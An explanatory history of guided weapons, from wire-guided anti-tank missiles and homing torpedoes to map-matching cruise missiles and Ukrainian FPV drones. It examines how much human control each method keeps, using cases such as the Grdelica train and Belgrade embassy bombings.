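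There is no firm hit rate for the Sagger in the 1973 war. TRADOC thought it impossible to say precisely how many tanks each kind of weapon destroyed, and reported only that combat stress and countermeasures "considerably reduced" the missile's effectiveness. In the first days, Israeli tanks attacked without enough infantry or artillery and suffered very heavy losses to Saggers and short-range rockets. Later analysis found that other tanks had destroyed more of them than missiles had.

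The wire made the Sagger immune to jamming, so the Israelis and Americans concentrated on the gunner, whom TRADOC called the system's "most vulnerable component". One tank in each platoon kept watch for missiles. When its crew saw one, they warned the others by radio and fired at the launch site, hoping to startle the gunner into over-correcting until he lost control of the missile. The tank under attack could drive behind cover, follow an erratic path, or turn sharply in the last few seconds, when the gunner had no time for another correction. Artillery fire and smoke also made the gunner's task harder.

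A dug-in gunner could control a vehicle's missiles from 80 metres away, with only a few square inches of periscope showing. TRADOC advised tank crews to fire back within 5 to 10 seconds to distract him, although the crews seldom knew where he was.

### Keeping the sight on the target

With the next generation of missiles, such as the American TOW (tube-launched, optically tracked, wire-guided), the gunner only had to keep the cross-hairs of his sight on the target. A sensor on the launcher detected an infrared source on the missile's tail and measured how far the missile was from the line of sight, and a computer sent corrections down the wire. Engineers call this semi-automatic command to line of sight.

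The gunner's remaining task is much easier. He does not have to control the missile at the same time, and a tank crossing his view at 12 miles an hour, two kilometres away, moves through only about 0.15 degrees a second. He still chooses the target, and he can call off the attack by swinging the sight onto empty ground, provided the missile has time to follow.

*XM-26 TOW* (Burns, 1994), a master's thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, describes the TOW missile's first use from helicopters in combat. In April 1972 the US Army sent two old helicopters with experimental TOW sights to South Vietnam, where North Vietnamese tanks were advancing. On 26 and 27 May the helicopters destroyed 12 tanks in and around the city of Kontum, several of them from more than two kilometres away. On another mission a crew fired three missiles from 2,800 metres at the legs of a water tower, each 18 inches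 (46 centimetres) thick, and hit two of them, but the tower stayed up.

The South Vietnamese campaign also allows a comparison with the SS-11, an older French missile that the gunner steered by hand. In VHPA's *first use of wire guided missile information*, a page from an association of Vietnam helicopter pilots, a gunner describes launching one from about 800 metres at an opening about one foot (30 centimetres) by six. His co-pilot flew the helicopter while he "flew" the missile.

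| Missile and setting | Fired | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| TOW, demonstrations in West Germany, 1968 and 1971 | 62 | 57 (92%) |
| TOW, combat in South Vietnam, 1972–73 | 162 | 124 (77%) |
| SS-11, combat in South Vietnam, spring 1972 | 21 | 3 (14%) |

The TOW figures come from Burns and the SS-11 figure from Weapons and Warfare, which also reports a lower TOW score, 50 hits from 81 shots during the spring offensive. The Burns figures are better documented. Some of the difference may come from how people counted, since the TOW crews sometimes fired several missiles at one target.

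The SS-11 hit with three of 21 shots, a sample so small that its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 36 per cent. Even 36 per cent would be less than half the rate that Burns gives for the TOW. Burns also cites an American analysis of June 1972 that gave the TOW a five-to-one advantage in the chance of destroying a target with one shot.

Not all of this advantage came from easier steering. Some SS-11 crews flew close to the ground in the far north, where the army did not send the TOW helicopters because the enemy had shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles. The TOW crews usually flew at about 2,500 feet (760 metres), and ground fire never hit the first team's helicopters. Most of the tanks the TOW crews fired at were standing still and did not try to escape. Burns writes that the same tactics would have been suicidal against a better-equipped enemy.

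### Why combat results fall short of tests

Most of the TOW's misses in Vietnam had little to do with how well the gunner steered. Burns lists 11 misses by the first of the two teams that used the helicopters. Only three came from poor tracking, and the other eight were shots at targets beyond the missile's range. Crews had known the distance to their targets in tests, but in combat they had to estimate it without a laser rangefinder, often for a tank under trees or beside a building. Enemy fire also encouraged them to stay as far back as possible.

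Darkness was a worse problem. At night, the missile's infrared source and the flares dropped to light up the target dazzled the gunners. A red filter stopped the dazzle but made the target harder to see. Some missiles also arrived with dented cases or water in their boxes, and about 7 per cent of those fired in combat failed for technical reasons.

Tests usually measure how well an operator can steer a missile towards a target he has already found, within range and in good light. They leave out much of what he has to do before firing and most of what an enemy does to disturb him. Such disturbance affects hand-steered missiles more, because a frightened gunner makes bad corrections and the missile follows every one. With a sight-following missile, the gunner's errors matter less, but he still has to keep looking at the target until impact. *An Ode to the Sagger Drill*, published by the Association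 of the US Army, points out that smoke, return fire and a target that moves out of sight can still defeat sight-following missiles, which remain the most common type of anti-tank missile.

### Watching until impact

The gunner of a wire-guided missile sees the target only from where he is sitting. After 1945 the United States again put television cameras in its weapons, this time in bombs, as it had in the TDR-1 drone of 1944.

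The US Navy first used the Walleye, a television-guided glide bomb, over Vietnam in 1967. The crew chose an aim point on the screen before release, and the bomb's electronics tracked that point by the contrast between light and dark. Later versions, and other American bombs, added a radio link that sent the picture to the aircraft and the crew's commands to the bomb. The operator could then choose the aim point after release, shift it as more detail appeared, or steer the bomb into open ground. FPV pilots in Ukraine, who fly small drones through their cameras, rely on the same kind of two-way link.

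With a camera in the weapon, the operator no longer has to watch two things at once but, as with the TDR-1, has a narrower view. A camera that sees 2.5 degrees to either side covers a strip about 220 metres wide from 2.5 kilometres away, but only about 44 metres wide from 500 metres. As the weapon gets closer, the picture shows the aim point in more detail but less of its surroundings, so anything that approaches from the side may come into view only when very little time is left.

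### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. A passenger train was on the bridge when the first bomb arrived and cut one of its five carriages in half. The aircraft came round again and dropped a second bomb, which also hit the train. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reported at least ten dead and 15 injured.

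The committee's report calls the weapons laser-guided, but it also quotes the US Deputy Defense Secretary, John Hamre, calling them "electro-optically guided". That term usually means guided by a camera. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a newspaper report that the weapon was an AGM-130. Satellites guide this bomb for most of its flight, and a crew member can then steer it using its video picture. An AGM-130 fits NATO's account much better than a laser-guided bomb would.

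General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave that account the next day. He said the pilot was many miles away and could not see the bridge directly. The pilot was watching an aim point on a screen about 5 inches (13 centimetres) across when, with "less than a second to go", he saw a flash of movement, which was the train. He could no longer divert the bomb.

If the operator had less than a second, he could not have saved the train, because at 250 metres per second and with a half-second delay he could have moved the point of impact by less than 4 metres.

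But the length of the warning is in dispute. Amnesty International cites a German newspaper's report that the video NATO showed to the press ran at three times real speed, which made the train appear to rush onto the bridge. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to watch. If Clark took his estimate from the sped-up video, "less than a second" could have been nearly three seconds.

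Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the prosecutor a technical report on the video, argued that the operator had much longer. He also argued that the aircraft was a two-seat F-15E, in which a weapons officer controls the bombs while the pilot flies, and that this officer deliberately aimed at the train.

The committee rejected the last claim. It found that the cross-hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and that the train came into view only after the bomb's release. A few seconds before impact the aim point dropped by a couple of feet, which suggested that the officer was still aiming at the bridge. The committee thought it irrelevant whether the pilot or the weapons officer controlled the bomb, since either would have been doing several things at once in a fast aircraft in a combat zone. It concluded that, even on Wenz's estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than 7 or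 8 seconds to react.

Seven seconds is long enough to steer a bomb away from a bridge, but the officer at Grdelica expected the bridge to be empty. He needed part of that time to notice and recognise the train, and then had to decide to give up the attack and find somewhere harmless for the bomb to land. The half-second delay in the earlier calculations applies to someone who already knows what he is trying to do and only has to correct an error. Hick, Craik's colleague at Cambridge, later showed that people take longer to respond as the number of possible responses grows, even when they know all the possibilities beforehand.

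The camera's narrow view may also have shortened the warning. Suppose a bomb flies towards a bridge at 250 metres per second while a train crosses its path at 20, and the front of the train reaches the aim point one second before impact. A camera that sees 2.5 degrees to either side would show the train for only the last 2.2 seconds. These speeds and angles are illustrative, but they show how an operator could watch a live picture throughout the attack and still be surprised.

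Amnesty International's report came out a week before the committee's and responded to NATO's explanation. It argued that the attackers should have dealt with this problem before launch. They could have sent the same aircraft or another one over the area to check for approaching trains, then waited for the train to cross. The objection is strong, because the bridge would still have been there a few minutes later. Flying over the area might have exposed an aircraft to air defences, but the report does not discuss how great that danger was.

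### The second bomb

Reaction time cannot excuse the decision to drop the second bomb. Clark said that the pilot knew he had hit the train and not the bridge, believed he still had to destroy the bridge, and circled back. The pilot aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the side the train had come from. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and he saw only at the last moment that the train had slid forward into the bomb's path.

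Amnesty International argued that he knew the train was on the bridge when he dropped the second bomb, even if smoke hid its exact position. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that they can expect it to cause excessive civilian deaths. Amnesty said the attack should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify those deaths, and noted that NATO had not argued that it was.

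The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military target and found too little evidence against the crew to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but they agreed that the incident did not meet the criteria for an investigation. They also found no grounds to investigate the commanders.

The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate the crew's two decisions. The officer was again short of time once the second bomb was close to the bridge, but before he released it he had time to wait for the smoke to clear, or he could have gone home. The live picture from the first bomb had already shown him that there was a train on the bridge.

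More time did not always lead to better judgement. Two days later, near Djakovica in Kosovo, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles in convoys that included refugees for more than an hour. According to the committee, most estimates put the dead at 70 to 75. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from the aircraft's height of about 15,000 feet (4,600 metres). At that distance, a tractor four metres long appears only about three times as wide as the smallest detail visible to a person with normal eyesight. Somebody expressed doubt about the convoy at about 12:40, and the attacks were suspended at around 13:00, nearly two hours after the first bomb, until the target could be verified.

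## How did weapons come to home on a target without a person steering?

Steering by hand keeps a person busy until the weapon arrives, and in the meantime the enemy can blind, frighten or kill him. A homing weapon follows the target with its own sensor, so the crew can turn away or hide after launch. The first homing weapons to enter service, in 1943, were torpedoes that followed the sound of a ship's propellers.

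### Torpedoes that followed sound

An ordinary torpedo ran in a straight line at a set depth, so the crew had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Germany's first homing torpedo, the Falke ("falcon"), reached U-boats in early 1943. It was slow, but according to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, this was acceptable because the navy wanted to use it against merchant ships. The Zaunkönig ("wren") followed in September, for use against the warships that escorted convoys. Its designers tuned it to the noise that an escort's propellers make at 10 to 18 knots.

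The American equivalent was a small torpedo that aircraft dropped on submarines. The navy called it the Mark 24 mine to conceal what it did, and its nickname was Fido. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of American homing torpedoes, reports that the project took 17 months from its first request to its first success.

Fido had four underwater microphones spaced around its body. The body blocked some of the sound from the far side, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left microphone than in the right. A circuit compared the two signals and turned the rudder to steer towards the stronger one. The other two microphones guided it up and down in the same way. This was a complete guidance loop, with the difference in loudness as the error.

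Fido worked well. A 1946 US Navy analysis counted 204 Fidos launched against submarines, which sank 37, a rate of 18 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for depth charges dropped from aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes* credits Fido with about 15 per cent of all enemy submarines sunk from 1943 onwards. That is too high, because Germany alone lost more than 500 submarines in those years. The Naval Submarine League gives 15 per cent of the submarines sunk by aircraft, which fits the numbers better.

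Fido could not distinguish a U-boat from a British warship, so its designers added a switch that overrode the homing system and took the torpedo back down if it rose to within about 12 metres of the surface. Allied aircraft also did not drop Fidos when working alongside warships. Even so, one chased the British aircraft carrier *Biter*. A later version that submarines fired at escorts would not home below a set depth, to protect the submarine that had launched it. Of the 106 fired, 33 hit.

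### Louder than the ship

The Germans first used the Zaunkönig, an acoustic homing torpedo, on a large scale between 20 and 22 September 1943, against two convoys in the North Atlantic. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of an official American study, reports that the U-boats sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged another escort. It attributes at least two of the sunken escorts and the damaged one to homing torpedoes. A German war order claimed 12 escorts sunk. U-boats dived after firing, partly to avoid their own torpedoes, so their crews had to judge the results by listening, and an explosion in a ship's wake could sound like a hit.

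The torpedo turned towards the loudest noise of the right kind, so the Allies used a louder noise to draw it away from their ships. The usual device was a pair of metal bars or pipes that clattered together as a ship towed them about 180 metres behind it. According to Legion Magazine, a Canadian military history magazine, the Canadian navy began experiments on 21 September, during the battle, tested a noisemaker at sea the next day, and was distributing 400 sets days later.

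The Allies did not know exactly how the torpedo worked, so their countermeasures differed. The British thought that its microphones might barely detect sound from behind. In that case a torpedo could pass over the noisemaker and pick up the ship ahead, so they planned to tow two noisemakers side by side. The Americans assumed that the torpedo could detect sound from every direction and towed one. The noise also interfered with the escort's sonar and gave the U-boat early warning that a ship was coming.

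A captain could instead slow down. A ship at 7 knots was so much quieter than one at 15 that the torpedo could follow it from only a fifth of the distance, but a slow ship was an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. The study could not measure how many ships the noisemakers saved, because crews usually noticed only the torpedoes that hit.

### The Bat and the pigeons

The Bat was an American glider carrying a 450-kilogram bomb. It sent out radar pulses and followed the echoes, according to NIST, the US standards agency, whose predecessor built it. The Otago Daily Times' *Controlled by Radar* (1945), a report of the US Navy's announcement, describes how the crew sighted the target, pointed the Bat in the right direction and pressed a button. The Bat would then follow the target, and could keep to one particular ship in a convoy even if that ship changed course.

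A patrol bomber launched the first two Bats in combat on 23 April 1945, at ships in Balikpapan harbour in Borneo, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945*. By the navy's own account, reported in the Otago Daily Times, Bats destroyed many tons of Japanese shipping before the war ended. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* calls the Bat the world's first operational guided missile that needed no operator input after launch. This applies only to flying weapons, because homing torpedoes had already been in use for two years.

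A steel ship on open water returns a strong echo against a flat background, but near a coast, echoes from the land often confused the Bat. The crew had to release it where the strongest echo would come from the right ship.

No guidance system of the 1940s could recognise a target by its shape, so one project used pigeons. B. F. Skinner's *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) describes how he and his colleagues trained the birds to steer an American glide bomb called the Pelican. A lens in the nose projected an image of the ground onto a screen, a pigeon pecked at the target, and pecks away from the centre corrected the bomb's course. Three birds worked at once, and the majority decided. One pigeon kept an imaginary missile on a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes. Skinner proposed training some birds to recognise a class of target, such as ships at sea, and others to recognise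 particular places from reconnaissance photographs. In 1944 a committee of scientists watched a pigeon perform perfectly but had trouble not laughing, and the government ended the project. The navy revived it after the war under the name Orcon, for "organic control". The U.S. Army's *its a bird its a plane* says the revival ended in 1953, when electronic guidance had proved reliable.

### How a homing weapon steers

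The simplest rule for a homing weapon is to keep pointing at the target. The German acoustic torpedo steered roughly this way. Because the ship keeps moving, the weapon has to keep turning, most sharply when it is close, and it ends up behind the ship. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* calculated that most torpedoes approaching from ahead would miss on the first pass because they could not turn sharply enough.

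Sailors have long used a better rule for the opposite purpose. If another ship stays on the same compass bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. A sailor who notices this changes course, while a homing missile steers to bring it about. The important quantity is the rotation of the line of sight, the straight line from the weapon to the target. If the line does not rotate and the distance is shrinking, the weapon will hit. If the line rotates, the weapon turns in the same direction, but faster:

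rate at which the weapon turns = *N* × rate at which the line of sight rotates

Engineers call this proportional navigation, and *N* is a fixed number greater than one.

Suppose a missile is five kilometres from a ship and flying straight at it at 250 metres per second, while the ship crosses its path at 10 metres per second, or about 20 knots. The line of sight from the missile to the ship rotates at 10/5,000 = 0.002 radians per second, or about a ninth of a degree per second. If the missile flew straight on, it would pass 200 metres behind the ship 20 seconds later.

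If *N* were 1, the missile would turn as fast as the line of sight and just keep pointing at the ship, like the dog. If *N* is 3, it turns three times as fast as the line, so its nose moves ahead of the ship and the line rotates more slowly. When the nose is about 2.3 degrees ahead, the line stops rotating, and the missile can fly straight to the point where it will meet the ship. If the ship turns, the line starts to rotate again and the missile corrects its course.

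In its basic form, the rule does not require the target's distance or speed. A sensor aboard the weapon also gets a stronger signal as it nears the target, and the electronics react much faster than a human operator.

The rule also requires no information about what the target is. The sensor has to supply only a direction, such as that of the hottest or loudest point it can detect, so the weapon will follow a burning flare as well as a jet engine. Designers can make decoys less effective, for example by having the sensor reject heat sources that are too hot to be engines, but this still does not identify whose aircraft the weapon is following.

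### What information does the weapon have about its target?

A weapon can follow a signal, find a fixed place, or search an area for a type of object. Designers often combine these methods in one weapon, but the person who launches the weapon has a different decision to make with each method.

| What the weapon uses | Examples | What a person decides, and when | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
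| A signal, such as heat, sound or a radar echo | Homing torpedoes, Bat, heat-seeking missiles | Which object to attack, usually just before launch | It follows a decoy or a stronger signal nearby |
| A stored map or picture of a fixed place | Tomahawk, Pershing II | Which place to attack, often days or more before launch | The place is not what the planners believe it is |
| A description of a class of object | Some anti-ship missiles, Harpy, the original Brimstone | Which area to search and what kind of object to attack | It finds an object of the right kind that nobody wanted to hit |

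When a weapon homes on a signal, the person's choice of target is least reliable if the sensor locks on only after launch, as it often does on a long-range anti-ship missile. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at British ships that their crews had detected by radar. A British warship launched chaff, a cloud of thin strips that reflect radar, which seems to have drawn the missiles away. They then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies, and 12 men died. The Argentines had not chosen this ship as their target, though they were glad to have sunk it.

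### Finding a place from a map or picture

The American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that entered service in the 1980s, could find a building more than 1,000 kilometres away without homing on anything the building gave off. It flew mostly by inertial guidance, whose errors grow with time, and corrected those errors by comparing the ground with a map.

The method resembles that of a walker in fog who has an altimeter and a contour map. If he climbs 40 metres, drops 15 and climbs another 35, he can look for the one path on the map with that pattern. The missile calculated the height of the ground by subtracting its height above the ground, measured by radar, from its height above sea level, measured by air pressure. As it crossed a strip of land that planners had mapped, its computer compared the series of ground heights with the stored ones, found the best match and worked out how far the missile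 was off course.

This method, called terrain contour matching, doesn't work over the sea and works badly over flat land. Near the target, some Tomahawks also used a camera to compare the scene below with stored pictures. Bombing could disrupt this system by destroying buildings it used as landmarks.

The Pershing II, a nuclear ballistic missile that the US Army placed in West Germany from 1983, applied a similar idea. Unlike the V-2, it could correct its course after its engines stopped, because its warhead had a radar and fins. As the warhead fell, the radar scanned the ground around the target, a computer compared the result with a stored radar map, and the fins corrected the remaining error. Published estimates put the missile's CEP at about 30 metres, compared with roughly 400 for the missile it replaced.

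With a CEP of 30 metres, the chance of landing within 100 metres of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(100/30)²), or more than 99.9 per cent. For a V-1 with a CEP of 10 kilometres, the chance was about 1 in 14,000. The United States destroyed its Pershing IIs under the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

Map and picture matching confirms only that the missile is in the right place. Somebody has to find out before launch whether a headquarters has moved out since the photograph was taken, or whether families are sheltering in the basement.

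### Searching an area

Ships and vehicles, unlike fixed targets, can move between the photograph and the attack. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk with a range of about 450 kilometres. At 880 kilometres an hour the missile needed half an hour to fly that far, and a ship sailing at 30 knots could travel 28 kilometres in that time. The missile therefore flew a search pattern when it arrived and attacked a ship that its sensors found there. The officer who fired it had chosen an enemy ship and the stretch of sea where he believed it to be, but he could not be sure that the missile would find that ship and not another. The navy withdrew the weapon in the 1990s without using it in combat.

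The Israeli Harpy is a small one-way drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's transmissions, then dives on the source. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares it with the American HARM, a missile that also homes on radar transmissions. A HARM flies for only a few minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a radar he already knows about. A Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, so its operators can launch it without knowing of any particular radar.

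The HARM and the Harpy home on a transmitting radar in much the same way, but the people who launch them make different decisions. The HARM pilot chooses a radar, while the Harpy's crew chooses an area, a period of time and the types of radar to attack. The crew's decision can be reasonable if the only such radars in the area belong to enemy air defences. It is harder to justify if the enemy has put one beside a hospital, because nobody looks at the site between the time the Harpy finds the radar and the time it dives. The same manufacturer later built the Harop, which has a camera and a link to an operator who can choose the target and call off the attack.

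### Brimstone

The British Brimstone is the clearest example of how one missile can need different kinds of human control in different wars. The Royal Air Force ordered it in the 1990s to destroy columns of tanks. A fast jet that has to keep a laser on each tank can attack only one or two before it must leave, so the designers gave Brimstone a radar that could find vehicles by itself. John Markoff's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (New York Times, 2014) reports that the missile could distinguish tanks from cars and buses without human help and hunt for targets within an area chosen beforehand. If it found nothing there, it would destroy itself.

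The first version of Brimstone entered service in 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents rather than columns of tanks. Insurgents in Afghanistan drove the same pickup trucks and motorcycles as everyone else, so the missile's ability to recognise a truck by radar was of little use in deciding whether to attack it. By most published accounts, the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may open fire, also required a person to select the particular target, and the first version did not allow this.

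In 2008 the manufacturer, MBDA, began converting existing missiles to a dual-mode version with a laser sensor as well as the radar. One of the aircraft's crew, or a soldier on the ground, points a laser at the target and the missile homes on the reflected spot. The radar can help it follow a moving vehicle late in the flight. The person with the laser can keep checking the vehicle until impact, and can move the spot to empty ground if a child runs towards the vehicle, as long as the missile has time to turn.

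In laser mode, somebody must have a clear view of the target and keep the laser on it until the missile arrives, and cloud or smoke can block the beam. The crew can no longer fire a dozen missiles at a dozen vehicles and fly home. These drawbacks would have been serious for the original task, since a crew facing a column of Soviet tanks would not have needed to inspect each one.

Britain later supplied Brimstones to Ukraine, which launched them from trucks starting in 2022. Ukrainian forces usually couldn't see vehicles far behind Russian lines well enough to hold a laser on them, so the radar mode was useful again. The case for using it depended on the judgement that almost all vehicles in the area would be military, which could be right in one place and wrong in another even though the missile was the same.

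### Changing the target in flight

Designers also began to give long-range missiles communications links. The Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets controllers send it to another target in its memory or to new coordinates, or make it circle while they decide. A flight of 1,000 kilometres takes about 68 minutes, which is long enough for controllers to learn from a drone or a soldier near the target that a convoy has left or civilians have arrived.

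The link does not supply new information about the target, so if nobody is watching the building, the controllers have no reason to send an order. Jamming the link can also prevent an abort if the missile continues when it receives no signal, whereas American nuclear bombers under positive control did not continue without an order.

The British and French Storm Shadow has a different safeguard. Near the end of its flight, a camera compares the scene ahead with a stored picture of the target. If they do not match and planners have judged a miss too dangerous for civilians, the missile flies to a spot chosen beforehand and crashes there. This helps protect against navigation errors, but it is not an abort, because no person makes a decision after launch. It also gives no protection if the building in the picture is the wrong target.

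### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs worked as designed. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 15 other people.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave the American account to a congressional committee that July. The agency had wanted to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav government body that bought and sold arms. It had the correct street address, but its maps did not show the building. An officer estimated the location by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, a technique far too rough for choosing a bomb's aim point. The headquarters was about 300 metres from the estimated location.

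Two later checks should have caught the mistake. The military's databases of places its forces must not bomb still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Reviewers then confirmed that the coordinates matched the building in the photograph, but did not independently check what the building was.

China never accepted this explanation. In October 1999 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported claims by unnamed NATO officers that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military radio signals. The United States denied it. The committee that advised the UN war crimes prosecutor, which also examined the train bombing at Grdelica, accepted that the attack was a mistake. It said the aircrew were not responsible, because their superiors had given them the wrong target, and recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation.

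On the American account, greater accuracy could only have made things worse, because the satellite-guided bomb went to the coordinates it was given and a less accurate one might have missed the embassy. The crew had a way to call off the attack, since the B-2 carried two people and a working radio on its flight of about 15 hours from Missouri. Tenet said that one intelligence officer had doubted the building's identity and telephoned colleagues about it in the days before the strike, but no one who heard the officer's doubts took the building off the target list.

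## Why did human pilots return to one-way weapons in the war in Ukraine?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, homing weapons had been in service for almost 80 years. Yet the most common guided weapon of the war is a drone that a person steers until it hits or the link fails. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays a Financial Times article, reports that Ukraine planned to build at least three million such drones in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million. They are cheap because a pilot guides them in place of an expensive sensor. The pilots work remotely, so unlike the kamikaze pilots of 1944 they survive and can fly more drones.

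### A racing drone with a warhead

The weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes it based on six months on a Ukrainian drone team. It has four propellers, measures 18 to 30 centimetres along each side and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot wears goggles showing the view from a camera in its nose and flies the drone into the target.

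Hobbyists designed these aircraft for racing and aerobatics. The Ukrainian versions have no compass, satellite receiver or inertial system, so the pilot relies on his knowledge of the ground and on directions from a navigator, who usually also sees pictures from reconnaissance drones.

Every homing missile carries a sensor and a computer that can separate the target from its background, and the explosion destroys both. An FPV drone carries only a camera and a radio, because its pilot recognises the target. The pilot can fly another drone a few minutes later. The American TDR-1 of 1944 worked on the same principle, but needed a second aircraft nearby to control it.

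According to Jajcay, one sortie used about $500 of equipment and 43 per cent of sorties hit, so each hit cost roughly $1,200. The American Javelin, an anti-tank missile that homes on a heat image, costs about $100,000 or more by most published figures, but it does far more damage. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. At Jajcay's rate, 15 hits would take about 35 sorties and cost $17,500. That is still much less than the price of a Javelin, but a tank is unlikely to stay within reach for that many attacks.

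The drone's low speed also makes it easier to steer by hand. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 3.6 seconds to cover its last 100 metres. If the delay between picture and response is half a second and the drone can accelerate sideways at the rate of gravity, the pilot can still move the point of impact by about 47 metres. A missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers the same distance in 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a correction to take effect.

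Shortages also help explain why Ukraine uses so many FPV drones. Watling writes that after its failed offensive of 2023, Ukraine was short of soldiers and could not rely on American supplies, so it concentrated on a weapon it could make itself. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they lacked alternatives. Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. He could not remember striking anything beyond mortar range. Mortar shells cost less than $100 each, and he advised NATO armies to buy mortars instead.

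### How often do FPV drones hit?

The largest figures come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, including nearly 240,000 on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy ones. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026), this total combines strikes by FPV drones with strikes by bombers, which drop munitions and return. *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the 2026 total had passed 800,000 by 22 June.

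Fedorov's estimates of the drones' importance have risen too. For 2025 he credited them with over 80 per cent of destroyed targets, and in June 2026 with over 90 per cent of Russian losses. By September, when he had left the ministry, he put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). These figures measure different things, so they do not form a clear trend.

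The units that count strikes also benefit from the count. According to UATV (2026), they earn "e-Points" for every confirmed strike and exchange them for drones and other equipment. The video requirement makes it hard to invent a strike, but a video of an explosion does not show whether the target can be repaired. Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts put the number of Russian guns destroyed by drones at about half the number publicly claimed, because the Russians recover and repair many damaged guns.

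These totals don't give a hit rate without the number of launches. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave totals of over 11,000 combat sorties a day and over 150,000 verified targets for March 2026. Dividing the targets by the month's sorties gives 44 per cent, but a bomber can hit several targets in one sortie, and Syrskyi did not say which flights he was counting. Production figures allow another rough comparison. If Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, its 820,000 strikes equal 18 per cent of that number, even counting the bombers' strikes. Some of the remaining drones will have been faulty, used in training or still in store.

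Counts of individual flights give better evidence. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The statistics Jajcay kept for his own team break down approximately as follows.

| Result of the sortie | Share |
|---|---|
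| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to the team's own side's jamming | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | About 10% |

The last row would include drones that ran out of battery or crashed into trees and power lines. The table leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. When Jajcay included them, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. A quarter of the drones could not take off because of faults.

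About 53 per cent of the drones launched by one team on one part of the front reached the target. This is above RUSI's range, but one team is a small sample. Even RUSI's lower figure of 20 per cent is well above the 7 per cent of launched German guided weapons that hit or damaged ships in the Second World War.

### How the link fails

Jamming caused more than half of the team's failures. As with the German bombs of 1943, the jammer has the advantage of being closer to the weapon than the pilot is. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of the same power, the jamming signal it receives is 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. A small jammer on a vehicle can therefore drown out a much more powerful transmitter behind the front.

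Jammers also affect the side that uses them. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian infantry who heard a drone often switched on their portable jammers without checking whose it was. Up to a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies. If two drones flew on the same channel, one usually crashed, so a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency.

The second problem is the radio horizon. The radio signals that FPV drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so the ground eventually blocks them. Over smooth ground, the greatest distance in kilometres between two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres is roughly:

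*d* ≈ 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

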